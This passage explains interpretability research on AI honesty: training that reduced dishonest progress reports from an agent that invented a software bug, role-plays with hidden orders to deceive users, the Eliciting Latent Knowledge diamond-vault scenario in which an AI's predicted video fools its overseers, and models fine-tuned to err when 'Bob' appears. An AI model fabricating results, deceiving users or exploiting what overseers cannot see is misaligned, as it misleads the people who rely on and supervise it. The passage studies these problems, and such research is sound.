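They then put the model in situations where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked it for a progress report. On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25, so the removal doesn't by itself make a model less honest. Most of the improvement depended on those directions.

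The result was less clear in role-plays where the instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the untrained model's score, to 0.48. The trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 lower before, so most of the improvement must have depended on something other than those directions.

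A change in the lens's words is not enough to show that a model's representation has been corrected. When the researchers told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens. But a probe for Python code, with its lens part removed, hardly responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. A correction could similarly change the words that a model associates with a situation while leaving other parts of its representation the same.

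### Eliciting latent knowledge

These methods all require someone to know the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked what to do when nobody does. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief might cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. To predict this video, the AI may have to represent that the diamond is gone, but people can't tell this from the video.

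One approach is to train a probe, or a larger network called a reporter, to determine from the AI's activations whether the diamond is there. People label the training examples, so the examples can include only cases that people understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit such examples perfectly. One reports what the AI represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

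| Case | Diamond in the vault | Reporter that translates the AI's representation | Reporter that predicts human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in view of the camera (in training) | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a screen (never labelled) | No | No | Yes |

A difference-in-means probe could fail here as it did on statements about cities, where it mixed truth with association. In both labelled cases, the diamond is present exactly when it appears to be, so the probe would mix presence with appearance and could classify a hidden theft as safe. Marks and Tegmark solved their problem by adding statements with "not". The equivalent here would be to add hidden thefts labelled as thefts, but nobody can supply these examples if the deception is good enough. Worse, if people label a hidden theft as "safe", training penalises the reporter for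 answering correctly.

Training might also favour the wrong reporter because it is simpler. An advanced AI might represent the vault in terms that don't include diamonds, and translating those terms into an answer about the diamond could be complicated. Predicting what a person would believe might be easier for a system that already understands people well. Christiano and colleagues considered remedies such as penalising complex or slow reporters, and described a conceivable case where each would fail. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show how often the problem would occur in practice.

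Experiments on easier versions of this problem are encouraging. Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could often read the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in the probes' performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can represent the right answer separately from what it writes. But the researchers knew all the answers and had planted the errors, which made their task much easier than finding a theft that nobody could detect.

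### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An AI's representation that matches no human concept isn't necessarily mistaken. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar but useful concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only directions that captured something missing from human games and that could help another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves.

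Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through chess positions that illustrated these concepts. They first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its examples. This suggests that people can learn at least part of a concept that no human had named. With only four players, however, the study can't rule out that some of the gain came from practice with unusual positions.

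The study also depended on having an independent way to judge chess moves. AlphaZero won games, so its unfamiliar moves deserved attention, and anyone who doubts a move can play the position out with a strong program. A guard who doubts that the diamond is safe has no such check if the thief has faked the readings from every camera and sensor.
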